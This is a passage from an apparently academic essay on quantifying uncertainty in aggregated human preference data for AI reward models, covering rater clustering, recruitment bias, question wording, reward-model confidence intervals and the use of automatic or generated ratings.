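The dividing line is whether a behavior mainly affects the user or also affects others. Many disagreements then no longer need aggregation, including most of those about length and style that the experiments above simulate. The remaining disagreements are harder to resolve because they concern conduct toward third parties, and people may disagree about where the line falls. Gârbacea suggests settling the limits through open deliberation that people can contest, but doesn't say how to combine participants' views. If A, B and C were three policies on helping users write messages in someone else's name, a separate policy for each group wouldn't protect the people being impersonated. The developer would need one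 policy, and would have to choose among the same rules as before.

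## How uncertain is a combined preference?

Suppose the more cautious answer wins 52 percent of 57,750 comparisons, the number that Sana and colleagues extracted from PRISM. The textbook margin of error is ±0.4 points, which would make the majority for caution secure only if every comparison came from a different, randomly chosen person and there were no other kind of error. A fuller estimate would include at least five sources of error, and more data reduces only some of them.

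| Source of error | More comparisons from the same raters | More raters from the same source |
|---|---|---|
| Too few raters | Little help | Shrinks |
| Many comparisons per rater, counted as independent | Reported margin becomes more misleading | True error shrinks, but the reported margin is still too small |
| Unrepresentative recruitment | No help | No help |
| Wrong model | No help | No help |
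| The way the question was put | Little help | Only differences that vary at random between raters shrink |

### Many comparisons from the same people

The 57,750 comparisons came from 1,394 raters, or about 41 each. Someone who prefers the cautious answer once will probably do so again, so a rater's later comparisons partly repeat what the earlier ones revealed. The intraclass correlation measures this repetition. It is 0 if one person's answers are no more alike than those of strangers, and 1 if each person always answers the same way. Clustering multiplies the variance of the result by the design effect:

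design effect = 1 + (comparisons per rater − 1) × correlation

With an assumed correlation of 0.1, the design effect is about 5, so the effective sample is about 11,500 comparisons and the margin of error is ±0.9 points. Doubling the comparisons from each rater would raise the effective sample only to about 12,600, while doubling the number of raters would raise it to about 22,900.

The true correlation could be quite different. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, note that nobody has directly measured it among feedback raters. Their main concern is clustering by workplace, since raters at one vendor share instructions, schedules and upsetting material. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and make one judgment each, a correlation of 0.1 within groups means they provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters.

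Conditions that raters share can also shift the average. If stress affects a fifth of judgments and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose a comforting answer, the overall result shifts by 3 percentage points, and collecting more judgments does not reduce that shift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer this as a hypothesis to test, and most of their evidence of strain comes from content moderation, not preference ranking.

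A developer can allow for clustering by rater without knowing the correlation:

1. Draw 1,394 raters at random from the pool, allowing the same person to come up more than once.
2. Keep all of each drawn rater's comparisons together.
3. Recalculate the result.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95 percent of results.

Resampling raters imitates a new study that recruits different people. Resampling individual comparisons would instead imitate a study with a new person for every comparison, and the interval here would be less than half as wide as it should be. Resampling raters also accounts for the dependence between pairs in PRISM, where four scores from one rater can produce six pairs.

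Prompts need similar treatment if the conclusion is meant to apply to new ones. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), raters compared stories by reasoning models with stories by base models. There were 18 comparisons between models on particular qualities, each based on 140 judgments. Allowing for differences between raters and between story pairs made the intervals much wider, and only five of the 18 excluded an even split.

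Clustering matters most for small groups. Ten raters with 41 comparisons each supply 410 comparisons, which would give a margin of about ±5 points if they were independent. With the same correlation of 0.1, the margin is about ±11, and even that figure is unreliable because one unusual rater can change it a lot.

### Recruitment bias and Meng's identity

None of this helps if the people who agree to rate differ from those who don't. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the resulting error:

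error of the pool's average = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here N is the size of the population, n is the size of the pool, and σ is the standard deviation of the preference in the population, which is 0.5 for an evenly divided choice. The data defect correlation, ρ, is the correlation between taking part and having the preference, measured across the whole population. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds however the developer recruited the pool, provided the recorded answers are accurate.

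Suppose one million raters come from a population of 250 million, and ρ is just 0.005. The error is 0.005 × 15.8 × 0.5, or 3.9 percentage points, while the textbook margin for a million raters is ±0.1 points. A random sample of about 160 people would typically be as accurate as these million raters.

In this example, a correlation of only 0.005 means that people who like caution are about 17 percent more likely to rate. Of every 1,000 such people, 4.3 take part, compared with 3.7 of every 1,000 others. A gap like that could easily arise. Meng estimated a correlation of about the same size, −0.005, between answering a large 2016 election survey and supporting Donald Trump.

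The same correlation can't be applied to a much smaller pool, because a ρ of 0.005 is mathematically impossible with 1,394 raters from 250 million people. Holding the difference in willingness fixed makes more sense. If people who like caution are always 17 percent more willing to take part, the pool overstates their share by 3.9 points at any realistic size. A pool of 1,000 then gives as much information as about 139 random raters, and a pool of one million as much as about 161, so the extra 999,000 raters add as much information as about 22 random ones.

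As Kawano and colleagues point out, a developer can't estimate ρ from the pool alone. Kish's effective sample size doesn't include ρ either, since it accounts only for the precision lost to unequal weights. But a developer can report how large a difference in willingness to rate would overturn the result. A 52 to 48 majority disappears if people who like caution are about 8 percent more willing to rate (52/48 ≈ 1.08). A 60 to 40 majority would remain at any difference below 50 percent.

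### The test on vaccine surveys

Researchers can rarely check very large surveys against an official count, but they could for COVID-19 vaccination. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) compared survey estimates of how many American adults had received a first dose with official figures from January to May 2021. The survey sizes in the table come from an earlier version of the paper, *Are We There Yet?* (2021), and the errors come from a later summary in *Causal Modeling to Mitigate Selection Bias and Unmeasured Confounding in Internet-Based Epidemiology*. The last column gives the size of a random sample that would typically have the same error on an evenly divided question.

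| Survey | Respondents | Overestimate by May 2021 | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | About 250,000 a week | 17 points | 9 |
| Census Household Pulse | About 75,000 | 14 points | 13 |
| Axios-Ipsos | About 1,000 | 5 points | 100 |

By the standard formula, the largest survey's margin of error would have been about ±0.2 percentage points. Large samples made the wrong answers look precise, although they did not cause the errors. The researchers warned in a statement published by Oxford Sparks that "who is willing or able to respond" can badly bias even random samples.

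The pattern also appeared in India. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that a survey with a median of 25,000 respondents overestimated vaccine uptake by 37 points on average, while one with 2,700 was off by 14 points.

These errors may be larger than those in a typical rater pool, because willingness to answer a health survey is probably more closely related to vaccination than willingness to rate chatbots is to a preference for caution.

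### Errors from the question and the model

Wording can affect every rater in the same way. Psychologists have long known that people may choose one option over another and yet give the other a higher score. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* describes a rater who scored the same neutral reply about Kanye West at 87 and later at 54. The example suggests why this happens, since the reply could seem balanced or evasive and a small cue might decide which. The cue's effects average out if it varies at random between raters, but not if it is in the instructions that everyone reads.

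A developer can measure the effect of wording by randomly assigning raters to different versions of the instructions. If the result for a single wording is typically 3 points away from the average across wordings, a study that uses one wording has a typical error of 3 points from this source, and a study that averages four wordings has a typical error of 1.5 points, however many raters take part.

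Combining these sources of error gives a rough total for the 52 percent result. Sampling and clustering contribute a typical error of about 0.5 points, a 17 percent difference in willingness contributes 3.9, and the use of four wordings contributes 1.5. If the errors are unrelated, the total is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 4.2 points. Doubling the number of raters would reduce it by only about 0.01 points. The recruitment and wording figures are assumed, but with any similar figures, a developer should spend additional money on better recruitment.

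The budget leaves out model error, which is harder to quantify. Fitting several plausible models shows part of it. The recent British election forecasts suggest that it can be large, because one forecast's range often excluded another's estimate.

### Uncertainty about the average and spread among people

If half of raters score an answer at 20 and half at 80, the average is 50. Adding raters shrinks the margin of error on that average, from about ±6 points with 100 random raters to about ±0.6 with 10,000, but the standard deviation between raters stays at 30. More data would only give a more precise estimate of a score that nobody gave. Raj makes a similar point about pooled reward models, which fit an average rater who may not match any real person.

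Some reward models, such as those using Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional preference learning, give each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single number. A wide distribution could mean that people disagree about the answer, or that the model was trained on few answers like it. To separate the two, a developer could train several such models, each on a different resample of the raters. The typical spread within each model's distribution estimates disagreement, and the variation between the models' averages estimates uncertainty from limited data. Only the variation between models should shrink as the pool of raters grows. But the estimate of disagreement depends on the model's assumptions unless the data identify several judgments as coming from the same person.

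A useful report would give an interval and the number of raters for each group. For rankings, a developer can recalculate the order in every resample and count how often each model comes first. HUMAINE similarly reports each model's probability of being the best. Comparing separate intervals can mislead when the same raters judged both models, because a generous rater raises both scores. If each model's score has a standard error of 2 points and the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the difference has a standard error of only 1.3 points, so one model can be clearly ahead even when the two intervals overlap.

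### Confidence intervals for reward models

A reward model must also score answers that nobody has rated, which makes its uncertainty harder to calculate. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, derive confidence intervals for the case where some raters are more reliable than others. They change the Bradley–Terry formula to

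P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(reliability × (score of A − score of B))

The method models a rater's reliability as depending on information about the rater, such as age or education. If answer A's score is 1 point higher than answer B's, a rater with a reliability of 2 chooses A 88 percent of the time, and a rater with a reliability of 0.5 chooses it 62 percent of the time. The method alternates between improving its estimates of the scores and of reliability, holding the other fixed each time. It then uses a large-sample approximation to calculate a confidence interval for the difference between two answers' scores. If the interval includes zero, the data don't show which answer is better.

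The method assumes that everyone shares one underlying score for each answer. People who consistently prefer the opposite of the majority get a negative reliability, which Liu, Lu and Sun describe as non-expert or even adversarial behavior. That makes sense for a factual question, but for a question of taste it labels people with minority preferences as bad raters. The method also treats comparisons as independent when computing its intervals. With 41 comparisons per rater and a correlation of 0.1 among them, the intervals could be less than half as wide as they should be.

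No broader solution exists yet. In their statistical survey of RLHF, Liu, Shi and Sun describe valid inference as "largely open" when raters differ and developers choose new comparisons based on earlier ones.

### How training exploits uncertain scores

Reinforcement learning favors answers with high scores, and an answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Suppose a reward model scores 100 equally good answers, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The top-scoring answer will look about 2.5 points better than it is. If ten of the answers are of a kind that few raters have judged, and their errors are four times as large as the others', one of those ten will get the top score about 95 percent of the time. A reward model can therefore predict most choices well and still be wrong about the answers that training selects. The problem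 gets worse during training because the language model starts to produce answers unlike any that raters compared.

Training can also magnify a small bias. In the formula that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use, raising an answer's score by Δ multiplies its odds against another answer by e^(Δ/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty on drifting from the starting model. If a 3-point bias turns an even split into 53 to 47, the favored answer gains 0.12 in score. If λ is 0.1, its odds more than triple, so a model that used to give the two answers equally often now gives them in a ratio of 77 to 23.

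One remedy is to average several reward models, so that the quirks of any one matter less. Another is to subtract an uncertainty penalty from each score. Liu, Lu and Sun apply this idea to best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several answers and a reward model picks one. Their version picks the answer whose confidence interval has the highest lower bound, and they report that it can improve on ordinary selection.

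Choosing the answer whose interval has the highest lower end puts small groups at a disadvantage. Suppose a mainstream answer scores 1.0 ± 0.2, and an answer that mostly appeals to a small group scores 1.4 ± 0.8 because few of its members have rated anything. The lower ends are 0.8 and 0.6, so the mainstream answer wins despite its lower estimate. Recruiting more of the group's members would narrow the second interval, and that answer could then win if its estimate held up. Neither this caution nor recruiting more members from the same pool corrects recruitment bias, because all reward models trained on that pool share it.

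### What automatic scores add

AI judges can score every answer cheaply, and developers can use those scores to choose which answers people should judge or to correct the estimate from those judgments afterwards. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured the gain from each use separately. They used three preference datasets and 19 systems whose answers people had checked against cited evidence. They hid the human judgments, revealed only those that a method requested, and compared the method's estimate with the result from all the judgments.

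For sampling, they sorted answers into ten bins by automatic score and had people judge the same proportion of each bin. For estimation, they adjusted the human average if the answers that people judged had unusually high or low automatic scores:

corrected average = human average + b × (average score of all answers − average score of judged answers)

On the preference datasets, sorting the answers into bins reduced the mean squared error by 7 to 38 percent, and a linear correction alone reduced it by about as much. But the gains overlapped, so once the answers were in ten bins, even the best possible linear correction reduced the remaining error by only 1.00 to 5.27 percent across all the main tests.

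Asking people to judge more of the answers the AI judge seemed unsure about was riskier. Across the 19 systems, the effect ranged from cutting error by 49.5 percent to raising it by 71.7 percent. In one bad case, the AI judge was nearly certain about the top bin, so the rule cut human judgments there from 25 to five, but people accepted only 77 percent of the answers in that bin.

Intervals also became less reliable when early judgments determined where to collect the rest. One method that did this gave more accurate estimates than its fixed alternative for 17 of the 19 systems, but its 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 88.09 to 93.54 percent of the time. Very small bins caused problems even when early judgments didn't guide later collection. In one setting with 100 human judgments, 30 of 40 bins had only two each. A standard error calculated from two judgments is unreliable.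 If both give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero.

Liu, Zou and colleagues recommend starting with the simple method of sorting answers by score, sampling in proportion and averaging the human judgments. This saves money by choosing which answers to judge, but it doesn't address who judges them, because the study treated the existing human judgments as the truth.

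### Generated ratings for thin cells

A developer with two raters in a cell might ask a language model to answer as 10,000 more people with the same traits. The simulated ratings would show very precisely what the model predicts for the cell, but together they would be only one guess about what people in the cell prefer. If the developer counted each simulated rating as a real person's, the two real raters would have 0.02 percent of the cell's weight.

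Partial pooling can still use the guess as the prediction toward which it pulls the real raters' average. For an evenly divided question, the guess is worth 0.25/e² raters, where e is its typical error as a proportion. A guess that is typically off by 10 percentage points is worth 25 raters, as in the earlier example of partial pooling. One that is typically off by 20 points is worth about six, and one off by 30 points about three. Generating more ratings doesn't change these values.

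The developer can estimate e by comparing the language model's guesses with real results in cells with plenty of raters. The guesses may well be worse in thin cells, since language models have probably seen less writing by those people, and simulated respondents already exaggerate how closely opinions follow political views. Liu, Shi and Sun cite a 2026 method by Xia and colleagues that combines plentiful but biased AI labels with a few good human ones and is guaranteed to recover human preferences under certain conditions. Even that method needs human labels, so a developer should recruit at least a few dozen real raters from a thin cell before relying on generated ones.
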